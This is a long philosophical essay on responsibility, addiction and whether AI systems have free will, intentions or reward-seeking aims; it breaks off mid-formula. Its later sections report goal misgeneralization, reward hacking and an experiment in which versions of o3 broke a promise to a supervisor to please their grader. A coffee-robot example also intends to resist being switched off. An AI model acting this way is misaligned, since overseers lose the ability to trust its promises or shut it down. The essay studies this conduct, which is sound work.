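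Watson contrasts what a person wants with what she values. Her values are the principles and ends she would describe as part of a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. In his example, a furious squash player wants to hit his opponent but sees nothing good about doing so. On this account, people act unfreely when their own motivation stops them from doing what they most value. If Tom values fetching his daughter more than taking the pills, his craving is an obstacle, much like a locked door.

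But Austin may also have acted against his values when he took a second portion of ice cream, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. Watson concedes in a footnote that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion. He also admits that neither his theory nor Frankfurt's accounts for brainwashing. If somebody had conditioned Tom to love his addiction and think it worthwhile, he would pass both theories' tests.

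### Responding to reasons

The willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over taking the drug, as Sripada (2017) observes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, but they differ in whether taking it expresses who they are. So anyone who thinks that responsibility depends on control has to treat them alike. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known theory of this type.

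Their theory depends on a distinction between two kinds of control. Suppose a driver steers her car to the right. Unknown to her, the steering is faulty, and the car would have gone right even if she had turned the wheel to the left. She couldn't have made the car go left, so she lacks what Fischer calls regulative control. But she did guide it to the right in the normal way, unlike someone whose arm jerks during a seizure, and he calls this guidance control. She could still have *tried* to go left, but Frankfurt had a way to remove that option too. Suppose someone monitors her brain and would intervene at the first sign that she was inclined to turn left. She never is, so he does nothing, and it is hard to see how his presence could make her less responsible for turning right.

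Guidance control requires that the process leading to an action be responsive to reasons. To test this, we keep the process the same and change the reasons. For example, we ask whether Tom would have left the pills alone if his daughter had been taken ill at school, or if a police officer had been sitting in his kitchen. Fischer distinguishes recognising reasons from reacting to them. On his theory, the process must be able to recognise a wide range of reasons, including some moral ones, but it is roughly enough that it would have reacted to at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise.

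An addict is therefore not responsible if nothing would stop him, even if he sees exactly why he should stop. Tom may well be responsible if the police officer would have stopped him, even though the thought of his daughter at the gate didn't. This sets the bar rather low, since someone who could resist a craving only at gunpoint doesn't seem to have much control over it when there is no gun. It may be better to treat control as a matter of degree, so that Tom is responsible but less blameworthy than a father who did the same without a craving.

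How far these verdicts apply to real addicts depends on how resistible their cravings are. Philosophers have often assumed that addictive desires are irresistible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* attributes this assumption to William James and many recent writers, including Fischer and Ravizza. If most cravings are strong but resistible, the example of Frankfurt's unwilling addict still helps distinguish theories, but it is a poor guide to whether an actual patient deserves blame.

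The case of the willing addict is harder for Fischer than it looks. If the craving alone produced the action, the addict is excused, because no reason would have stopped him. But if he thought about his afternoon, decided that he preferred the pills, and took them, the craving resembles the faulty steering, since it played no part in what he did but would have forced the same result if he had decided otherwise. Frankfurt says the craving moves his willing addict both because of the addiction and because he wants it to, which leaves it unclear whether Fischer should excuse him.

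Responsiveness to reasons isn't sufficient either, because someone could secretly implant a responsive process in another person's brain. The process must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Responsibility and Control*, hold that this depends on its history, which must include the agent's "taking responsibility" for it. People do this as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame. If someone had secretly conditioned Tom to love his pills, Tom wouldn't have taken responsibility for the process that moves him, so this theory deals with brainwashing better than Frankfurt's or Watson's does. It may still be incomplete. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) describes an agent who acts intentionally, through a reasons-responsive process for which he has taken responsibility, and argues that he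 still doesn't really guide his action.

### Arpaly and Schroeder on what an act expresses

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, base praise and blame on intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Many defenders of desire count only desires that pass a further test, such as being desires the person wants to have, or would have if fully rational. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that Arpaly and Schroeder use no such test. They ask whether an act shows good will, by which they mean wanting, for its own sake, what is in fact right or good.

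Arpaly and Schroeder use the example of Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim even though he thinks he shouldn't. They think Huck deserves praise because he cares about the right thing, although he wouldn't describe it that way. This is awkward for Frankfurt and Watson, because Huck might well wish that his fondness for Jim hadn't moved him, and he has failed by his own stated values. Their theories would then treat the best thing he does as something his feelings made him do. Arpaly had already argued in an earlier book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, that praise and blame don't depend on autonomy. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her as asking instead whether a person's heart is in the right place.

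Whether Tom is to blame then depends on what his taking the pills shows about his concern for his daughter. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, an intrinsic desire affects feelings, attention and learning as well as action. So a craving might drive Tom to take the pills much more strongly than his concern for them would, and leaving his daughter at the gate needn't mean that he cares little about her. If he is distraught when he wakes up, and pays a neighbour to fetch her on his bad days, he evidently cares. If he would also have left her there to watch a football match, the addiction is a much weaker excuse.

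This theory avoids Watson's objection to Frankfurt because it doesn't give any desire special authority over the others. It has more difficulty explaining why addiction should excuse people. The dissertation *Responsibility and Addiction* argues that theories based on control explain this better than theories based on the quality of a person's will. Two fathers might care equally little about their daughters, though only one is addicted. If each leaves his daughter waiting, the addicted father had more to overcome. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that his craving explains part of what he did, so the act reveals less of his indifference. But he is just as indifferent as the other father, and if indifference is what we blame people for, it isn't obvious why he should be blamed less.

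### List's conditions for free will in a machine

Suppose that Tom's pharmacy uses an AI system to decide on repeat prescriptions, and it approves his third request in a month. Before asking whether the system is to blame, we need to know whether it *did* anything in the relevant sense. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

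- **Intentional agency:** the system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its own intentional states make the difference to what it does.

Christian List, who also helped develop the reason-based model of choice, proposes the same conditions for people and machines. To test whether a system meets them, he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as an agent that chooses. He borrows this method from Daniel Dennett, but Dennett often treats a successful explanation as what agency consists in, while List treats it as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

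The pharmacy system has causal control only if two things are true: it wouldn't have approved Tom's request without the goal of keeping customers supplied, and it would approve again if it had the same goal in similar circumstances. We might find that neither is true and that only low-level details of the computation predict what the system does, in which case it would lack causal control.

List argues that even a deterministic program can have more than one possible next action. The exact state of its circuits allows only one, but many exact states fit the same description of what the program represents and aims at. Some of those states may lead to approval and others to refusal, so both are possible at the level of description that matters for agency. He thinks people can have real options in the same way, even if their brains are deterministic.

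This shows that two outcomes can be possible, but not that the system controls which one happens. If an irrelevant detail of the circuits determined whether the system approved or refused, the outcome would be arbitrary from the system's point of view. Fischer raises this problem about human freedom, asking how adding an arbitrary alternative could give anyone control. List needs his third condition to answer this problem.

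Another worry is that the test is too easy to pass. A chess program considers legal moves and picks the one it scores highest, and a thermostat "chooses" whether to turn on the heating. List does not ascribe free will to either, because we can explain both well without mentioning choice. An explanation in terms of agency has to be clearly better, as it often is for people. He thinks it would also be better for an AI system so complex that no other explanation is practical. The evidence for free will then depends partly on how well we can explain the system. Researchers who learned to predict the pharmacy system from its circuits would have weaker grounds for calling it free, although the system itself would not have changed.

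List also argues that free agents can be predictable. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. He thinks systems that act only when prompted can be agents too, just as a hibernating animal is still an agent while its agency is dormant. He holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, so a machine that experiences nothing could have it.

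Tom's case is a problem for List's conditions. List says that someone who acts out of compulsion lacks free will, but Tom's craving is an intentional state, and it makes a difference to whether he takes the pills. List could say that refraining isn't a real option for Tom, but then he would need to explain which options a craving removes. Frankfurt's wanton raises a similar difficulty, since he may pursue what he wants intelligently and flexibly without caring which desires move him. A machine could meet List's conditions and still be a wanton.

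List doesn't claim that such a machine would be responsible for anything. He thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking. He suggests that great apes have free will but largely lack this capacity. He leaves open whether any current AI system has free will.

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

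Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that large language models are not morally responsible for their outputs. He doesn't discuss List, but he rejects several of the ideas that List relies on. His argument runs:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself in this way, an agent needs two things, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
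3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither of the two things, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. They therefore can't be morally responsible for what they produce.

A state has intentionality if it is about something, and Keshet calls that intentionality intrinsic if the state means something to whoever has it. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it, so a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. An action is self-attributed if the agent takes it as its own. When Tom promises to fetch his daughter, he understands that he has committed himself, and if he fails, he can recognize that and answer for it.

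Keshet thinks nothing like this happens in a language model. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token using those probabilities. In the standard formula, the probability of token $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is its score and $T$, the "temperature", is a setting that controls how much the output varies. Suppose the pharmacy uses a language model, and "approve" scores 2, "refuse" scores 1, and nothing else is in the running. At a temperature of 1, the model approves Tom's request with probability 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, the figure is 0.88. The same request can get different answers on different days, but only because of a random draw whose odds someone can change by adjusting a setting. Keshet says that randomness of this kind isn't authorship.

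Keshet extends the argument to models that write out intermediate steps or compare several draft answers before answering. They usually select a draft by its likelihood, its agreement with other drafts or an external score, and he denies that this amounts to weighing reasons. He also draws on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. Processing images as well as text may not solve Harnad's problem, since Keshet cites evidence that models that do so often neglect the image and rely on patterns in text.

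Keshet answers four objections:

- Treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but this doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system.
- Functionalists hold that having a mental state is a matter of having a state with the right causes and effects. Keshet replies that matching human inputs and outputs wouldn't show that a system owns what it produces.
- Compatibilists think that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Keshet accepts this, but says that language models do not respond to reasons in the way such views require.
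- Models can produce good moral arguments. But a model may say in one conversation that promises bind us and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as authoritative.

### Where List and Keshet disagree

The point about sampling doesn't affect List's position, because he never says that randomness makes a system free. A random draw doesn't create a choice, though it needn't rule one out, and his conditions apply just as well to a model that always picks the most probable token. Fischer likewise thinks that our responsibility shouldn't depend on whether the laws of nature fix our actions with 100% or 99% probability.

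Keshet also concludes too quickly that, because statistical patterns govern a model's behaviour, reasons do not. Electrical and chemical processes govern what Tom's brain does, yet he can respond to reasons. On Fischer's theory, we would have to find out how the pharmacy system behaves when the reasons change. If it refused Tom once it learned that the pills were harming him, and did the same in a wide range of similar cases, it would show some of the responsiveness to reasons that the theory requires. It would still have to recognise moral reasons and own the process that produced its decision. Keshet's account of training also omits the rewards for completing tasks that developers use to train many models. That weakens the inference from next-token prediction, though it doesn't show that any aims a model has are its own.

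Some of the dispute is about words. Keshet uses "free will" for the agency that responsibility requires, and List uses it for something that apes can have, so List could accept that today's language models aren't responsible for anything. Their substantive disagreement is about what would count as evidence of intentions. List thinks that if we can't explain a system well without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, this is good evidence that it has them. Keshet thinks this is evidence only that the ascription is useful, because beliefs and goals must also mean something to the system that has them.

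A future system might keep its promises from one conversation to the next, admit when it has broken one and try to put things right. This would answer Keshet's complaint about inconsistency. He could still say that the system was only simulating commitment, but he doesn't explain what would persuade him otherwise. List has the opposite problem, because a wanton could pass his test and he says little about what else it would need to be responsible.

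### The responsibility of makers and users

Even if the pharmacy system were responsible for approving Tom's request, its makers could be just as responsible. Frankfurt distinguishes being *fully* responsible from being *solely* responsible. If two people, unaware of each other, each flip a switch at the same moment, and either switch alone would have turned on the light, each person is fully responsible for the light going on. If someone deliberately turned Tom into a willing addict, that person and Tom might both be fully responsible for his taking the drug. A company therefore can't escape blame by showing that its product is an agent.

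Several people could be at fault for the approval. Perhaps the developer trained the system to approve as many requests as possible, the pharmacist switched off a warning about frequent orders, and Tom lied about his dose. We can ask what each of them knew, what they could control and what their conduct shows about their concern for others. None of these questions depends on whether the system has free will. Sven Nyholm, whom List discusses, describes such machines as partners in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage.

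Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and that aligning or regulating a model constrains its behaviour without making it a moral agent. His argument supports only the claim that the model isn't responsible, not that somebody else is. Fischer holds that responsibility requires knowledge as well as control, and a careful developer may have been unable to foresee what a system would learn to do. There may then be nobody responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. A law could still make the developer pay for the harm, but that wouldn't settle who deserves blame.

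Companies are a partial precedent. List argues that a well-organised company can also meet his three conditions, and people do blame companies as well as the managers who run them. But a company acts through employees who can recognise moral reasons and answer for what they did. If the pharmacy system approves Tom's prescription overnight, there may be nobody at work who could have recognised those reasons and answered for the decision.

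## How a machine's objective relates to what it does

The owner of Tom's pharmacy wanted a system that would supply customers with the medicines they need. This was the system's objective, but that doesn't mean the system pursues it, or pursues anything. Whether it does depends on how it makes decisions, and machines that behave alike can make them in very different ways.

### A planner that collects stamps

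The AI safety researcher Nate Soares imagined a robot that collects stamps. Its program uses the robot's sensors to build a model of the world, including how many stamps the robot has. For each available action, the program predicts how many stamps the robot would have afterwards, then picks the action with the highest predicted number. This is an expected utility calculation in which only stamps have value.

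Such a planner can't be weak-willed, because it is built to take whichever action it finds best for its objective. It can still fail to get stamps. If its model classifies stickers as stamps, it will collect stickers. It also looks only a turn or two ahead, so it will accept a bottle cap that it can trade for a stamp on the next turn, but ignore a die that it could trade for ten stamps next week.

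Soares thinks the robot in his story can really be after stamps, even though its program has no direct contact with them, only with its model of them. Some philosophers in the story conclude from this lack of contact that the robot must instead be trying to raise the number in its memory that records how many stamps it has. But the program has no more direct contact with its memory than with the stamps, since both are physical things that its actions may affect. Saying that the robot chooses stamps because it is choosing high numbers also explains one choice by another, without telling us how the robot chooses anything.

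A robot that maximises the number in its memory is possible, but it would run a different program. If $S$ is the number of stamps and $C$ is the number in memory, the two robots choose

$$\arg\max_a E[S \mid a] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\max_a E[C \mid a]$$

where "arg max" picks out the action $a$ with the highest expected value. As long as the memory is accurate, both robots do the same things. To tell them apart, we need a case where the two quantities diverge. Suppose we offer a choice between one stamp and no stamp, but with the second option we also add ten to the number in memory. The first robot takes the stamp, because it predicts that the other option would get it no stamps. The second robot takes the ten.

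If the robot takes the stamp, someone could insist that refusing the ten must have raised some other internal score by more. Reid's complaint about the "strongest motive" applies here, since a score invented afterwards could explain any choice. Soares is mainly arguing against the similar claim that, because people's wants are inside their heads, they only ever pursue their own pleasure. The example refutes that argument, since the robot's calculations all take place inside it but rank outcomes in the world. Whether people do care about anything besides pleasure is a separate question that needs evidence about people.

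### A rule that shoots at blue

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a much simpler robot. It moves forward a little, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser wherever the blue component of the image passes a threshold. If we watched it destroy one blue object after another, we would naturally say it wanted to rid the world of blue.

But suppose a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram every time, without effect. If someone fits the camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. (It would also shoot white things, since white has a large blue component.) The program doesn't represent a world with less blue in it or compare actions by whether they would lead to one. Its builders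 may have wanted to destroy enemies in blue uniforms, but the robot doesn't have that goal.

Alexander also imagines giving the robot a highly intelligent module that can watch what the robot does but can't change the rule. The module could understand holograms perfectly, but the robot would still shoot at them. A machine can therefore contain all the knowledge it would need to pursue a goal without any of that knowledge affecting what it does.

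However, a planner with a crude enough model of the world could behave in exactly the same way, and we could then tell the two machines apart only by looking inside them. Suppose the planner represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, gives every blue cell a negative value, and always predicts that shooting a cell will change its colour. It would also shoot at the hologram, and it wouldn't treat the lens as a threat.

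### What reward does to a network

Nobody writes the rule that a trained network follows. Developers let the network act, score the results, and adjust its numerical settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the simplest version of one common method, the adjustment after each action is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the settings, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the step. The term after $R$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and $R$ determines how far the settings move in that direction. The reward needn't be among the network's inputs, so a network could learn to do everything that earns reward without representing reward.

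Reward can also differ from the objective. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting rewards for passing checkpoints and never finished the race. Even when the reward matches the objective, it is unclear whether an agent will come to pursue the reward, the objective or something else.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents trained with rewards usually don't try to maximise reward, although textbooks often describe them that way. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button produces the reward, it still has no motive to seize the button, because thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier successes.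 Turner asks why we should expect the robot to care about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room where it was trained.

One argument that trained agents will seek reward is that training selects for agents that get a lot of it. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it produced people who mostly care about other things. Some learning algorithms are proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could do, since a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Turner noted that an algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy could force you to become a drug addict by sending you across the world to try cocaine for the first time.

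Turner allowed that reward can become a goal. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may have that thought strengthened too. In 2023 he added a note limiting his argument to methods like the one in the formula, which don't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that his claim fails even for these methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that runs its own learning procedure. That procedure could be to find out what earns reward in a new task and then do it.

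Early experiments fitted Turner's picture well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that an agent trained on this game has no internal representation of the coin.

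In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests. They had learned to pursue keys as a means to reward, and kept doing so even when the spare keys were useless. Other agents learned to reach a yellow line, but their training didn't determine whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time.

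These small networks had little opportunity to learn that reward existed, but language models' training data includes a great deal of text about how people train and grade such models. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how this would affect his argument.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested language models much as one would test the stamp robot. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so trying to satisfy the grader and trying to satisfy the developers produce the same behaviour. To separate these motives, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader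 rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time if they had described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

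The researchers also used documents about trivial matters, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was uneven, and on some tasks the evidence for it was mixed. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users often still seemed to favour the grader.

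These results fit Turner's account of the mechanism better than his forecast. On his account, if a network already reasons about what a grader will check, and this helps it score well, training will strengthen that reasoning like any other. He even suggested that training on many different tasks might strengthen it, since thoughts about reward are useful in all of them. But he expected reward to be at most a minor concern of trained agents, whereas in the late version of o3, beliefs about the grader outweighed beliefs about what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

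It is less clear that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks the grader's approval only as a means, for example to avoid modification. Turner reserved the name "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The promise experiment doesn't test for that preference, because the model could finish the task and please the grader at the same time.

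### When a system has desires

Daniel Dennett argues that a system has desires if we can predict it well by treating it as having them. He calls this the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. People do this when they play strategy games against a computer. They can't follow the program's code, but they know not to leave a border city undefended, because taking it would help the program win.

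By this standard the stamp robot has a desire for stamps, since we can predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations by supposing that it wants them. There is a weaker case for saying that the blue-shooting robot wants less blue. Supposing that it does lets us predict its behavior in an ordinary room but not with the hologram, where someone who has read its rule will predict more accurately. In the training levels of CoinRun, we can predict the agent equally well by supposing that it wants the coin or that it wants to go right, but when the coin is moved, only the second supposition predicts what the agent does.

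Langosco and colleagues use a formal comparison of this kind. They say that a system's behaviour $\tau$ is goal-directed if

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of that behaviour if the system is an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a "device" following a fixed rule, averaged over many possible rules. The result depends on how likely each goal and each rule is to begin with. In an ordinary room, for example, whether we judge the blue-shooting robot to be an agent or a device could depend on whether we initially thought simple goals or simple rules were more common in robots.

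Dennett also has to say the same thing about the blue-shooting robot and the crude planner that behaves just like it, which some philosophers will find hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes functionalists from interpretationists, who hold that desires belong to the whole creature and depend on how it behaves. A functionalist can say that only the planner has a desire, because only the planner contains a state that ranks outcomes and guides its choice.

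Timothy Schroeder uses neuroscience to support his theory that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The brain's dopamine-releasing reward system seems to be a common cause of the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention we associate with desire, and he argues that it produces a form of unconscious learning. Carolyn Morillo instead concluded from similar evidence that the activity of this system is pleasure and that desires are episodes of pleasure.

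On Schroeder's theory, the stamp robot has no desires because it doesn't learn, even though everything it does is aimed at getting stamps. The theory also implies, as critics have complained, that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still desire sunny days if representations of sunny days drove its learning.

On this theory, it is also unclear what the CoinRun agent desires. Its learning is driven by a check in the game's code for whether it has reached the coin. If we count the code as part of the system, perhaps the system desires the coin even as it runs past it. If we count only the network, we have to consider both the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which predicts how much reward is coming and helps determine what the actor learns. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had come to value a location, while the actor had learned to move right. So a theory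 based on learning could attribute a desire to the agent that doesn't match its behaviour. If its developers stop training it, it is also unclear whether it still has any desires, a question that rarely arises for people because they go on learning.

In slides for a talk on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx identifies a tension that may explain these results. Reward is supposed to be both a learning signal, which should be simple enough for a creature to have from birth, and what the creature is ultimately trying to achieve. Schroeder's theory makes the learning signal central, whereas Dennett looks at what the system seems to be trying to achieve, and in trained machines the two can differ.

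### A test for what an agent intended

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, avoid some of these difficulties by asking what an agent was acting *for*. They say that an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had the same outcome been guaranteed under it. Intention in this sense is closer to a motivating reason than to what Bratman means by intention, which is a commitment to a plan.

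In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To apply the test, suppose he counts the money as a gain of 10, the loss of the garage as 4, and the loss of the car as 1. Burning the garage is then worth $10 - 4 - 1 = 5$, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is more than 5, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth $-1$. He would still burn it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

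The test also applies to means. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, which requires getting beans, operating the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch the robot off before it finishes. The coffee is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1, so the plan is worth 7. If the beans were guaranteed, the robot could skip getting them and score 8. It could likewise skip resisting if it were guaranteed to stay on. It therefore intends to have beans and to stay on, although nobody gave it either goal. It doesn't intend the espresso machine's noise, because even if the noise were guaranteed, the robot would still have to operate the machine to get coffee.

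Some actions have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her taxes, and she wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the test to guarantee several outcomes together, and require that no smaller set would do. This requirement excludes side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter. Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend this death, because he didn't believe that hitting the pedestrian would kill his uncle.

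The formal version applies to an agent's policy $\pi$, which specifies what it does in each situation. The agent intends certain outcomes if they belong to a set $Y$ for which some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

$$E_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\leq\; E_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the expected utility the alternative would have if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes in $Y$ were fixed as they would have been under $\pi$. No smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ may satisfy the inequality.

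The circumstances matter when chance is involved. Suppose a recommendation algorithm scores 1 whenever its user watches something. Half of users prefer comedy and half drama, but everyone watches addictive videos, so showing those is worth 1. Always showing comedy is worth only 0.5, but it would be worth 1 if the drama lovers were guaranteed to watch anyway, so the algorithm intends to make them watch. By the same comparison with drama, it also intends to make the comedy lovers watch. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm still scores 1, but it didn't intend this because it would have happened whatever the algorithm showed. The choice of alternatives also matters. Showing each user what they like is worth 1 without any guarantees, so if this were the only alternative considered, the inequality would hold with nothing in $Y$, and the algorithm wouldn't count as intending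 anyone to watch.

The definition conflicts with Vogelmann's view that people can set a desire aside. Suppose Ruth values helping her colleague and impressing her boss at 5 each, and the act of returning the umbrella at −3. Returning it is then worth 7 in total, and not returning it would be at least as good only if both benefits were guaranteed, since one alone is worth 5. The definition implies that she intended both, but Vogelmann thinks she could have returned it only to help. This is no objection for machines that calculate expected utility, because they have no further step at which to set a value aside.

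### Applying the test to trained systems

We usually don't know what a trained system values or believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. They fix an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. In their notation, $\Gamma(M)$ is the system's policy in an environment $M$, and it intended the outcomes in $Y$ if

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{Y_{\pi \mid W}})$$

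where, again, no smaller choice of outcomes or circumstances would do. They prove that this agrees with the original definition if the system would choose the best policy under every possible change to its environment, and prefers its actual policy to another only when that policy is strictly better.

The first of these conditions is demanding, and without it the test is easy to pass. If we remove a blue object before Alexander's robot arrives, the robot doesn't shoot, so the behavioural test suggests that it intended to get rid of the object. But if we destroy the object and leave a blue hologram in its place, the robot still shoots, which suggests the opposite. Ward and colleagues accept that the test may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent.

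Ward and colleagues apply their account of intention to two CoinRun agents. The first had always found the coin at the end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. The second had learned from more varied levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere. Ward and colleagues conclude that an agent like this did intend to get the coin, because it stops heading for the end if the coin is in front of it. This is a reasonable conclusion, though a coin in an agent's path is easy to get rather than guaranteed. Ward and colleagues also couldn't check every combination of outcomes, so they showed only that the coin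 wasn't a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent.

Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by changing the prompt so that an outcome was already settled. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get him medical help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting if he had said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get him to say "monkey", and moved on once he had.

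These are single conversations, so they don't measure how often the behaviour occurs, and a sentence added to a prompt to fix an outcome also affects the model in other ways. This causes a problem in one of Ward and colleagues' own examples, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed when the outcome was already in place, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him how to make explosives in the first conversation.

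Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, just as Louis didn't recognise the pedestrian. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the word "C-4" may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional after all. Asking GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the French text describes would help to decide between the explanations. If it couldn't say, the first would be much more likely, but if it could, we still wouldn't know whether it had used that knowledge while translating.

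## Experiments on whether language models act on the aims they state

Ward and colleagues inferred what GPT-4 was trying to do from how its behaviour changed when they settled an outcome in advance. Asking the model would be easier. If the owner of Tom's pharmacy asked his AI system whether it puts patients' health before sales, and its answer reliably predicted which prescriptions it approved, he would have little need for such tests. People's stated intentions only roughly predict what they do, and researchers have recently tested whether language models' statements are any better. Most of these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have since replaced nearly all the ones tested.

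### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared seven models' statements about 56 values, such as loyalty, creativity and social power, with the actions the models chose. They tested each value in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health, work or religion. In the first task, the model rated how much it agreed with the value. In the second, it chose between two descriptions of actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. When asked about work in India, one model disagreed with social power as a value but chose to make the team's decisions and hold everyone to its deadlines.

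Statement and choice conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues also report an F1 score, which makes the gap look larger. In this study it comes to

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{2B + M}$$

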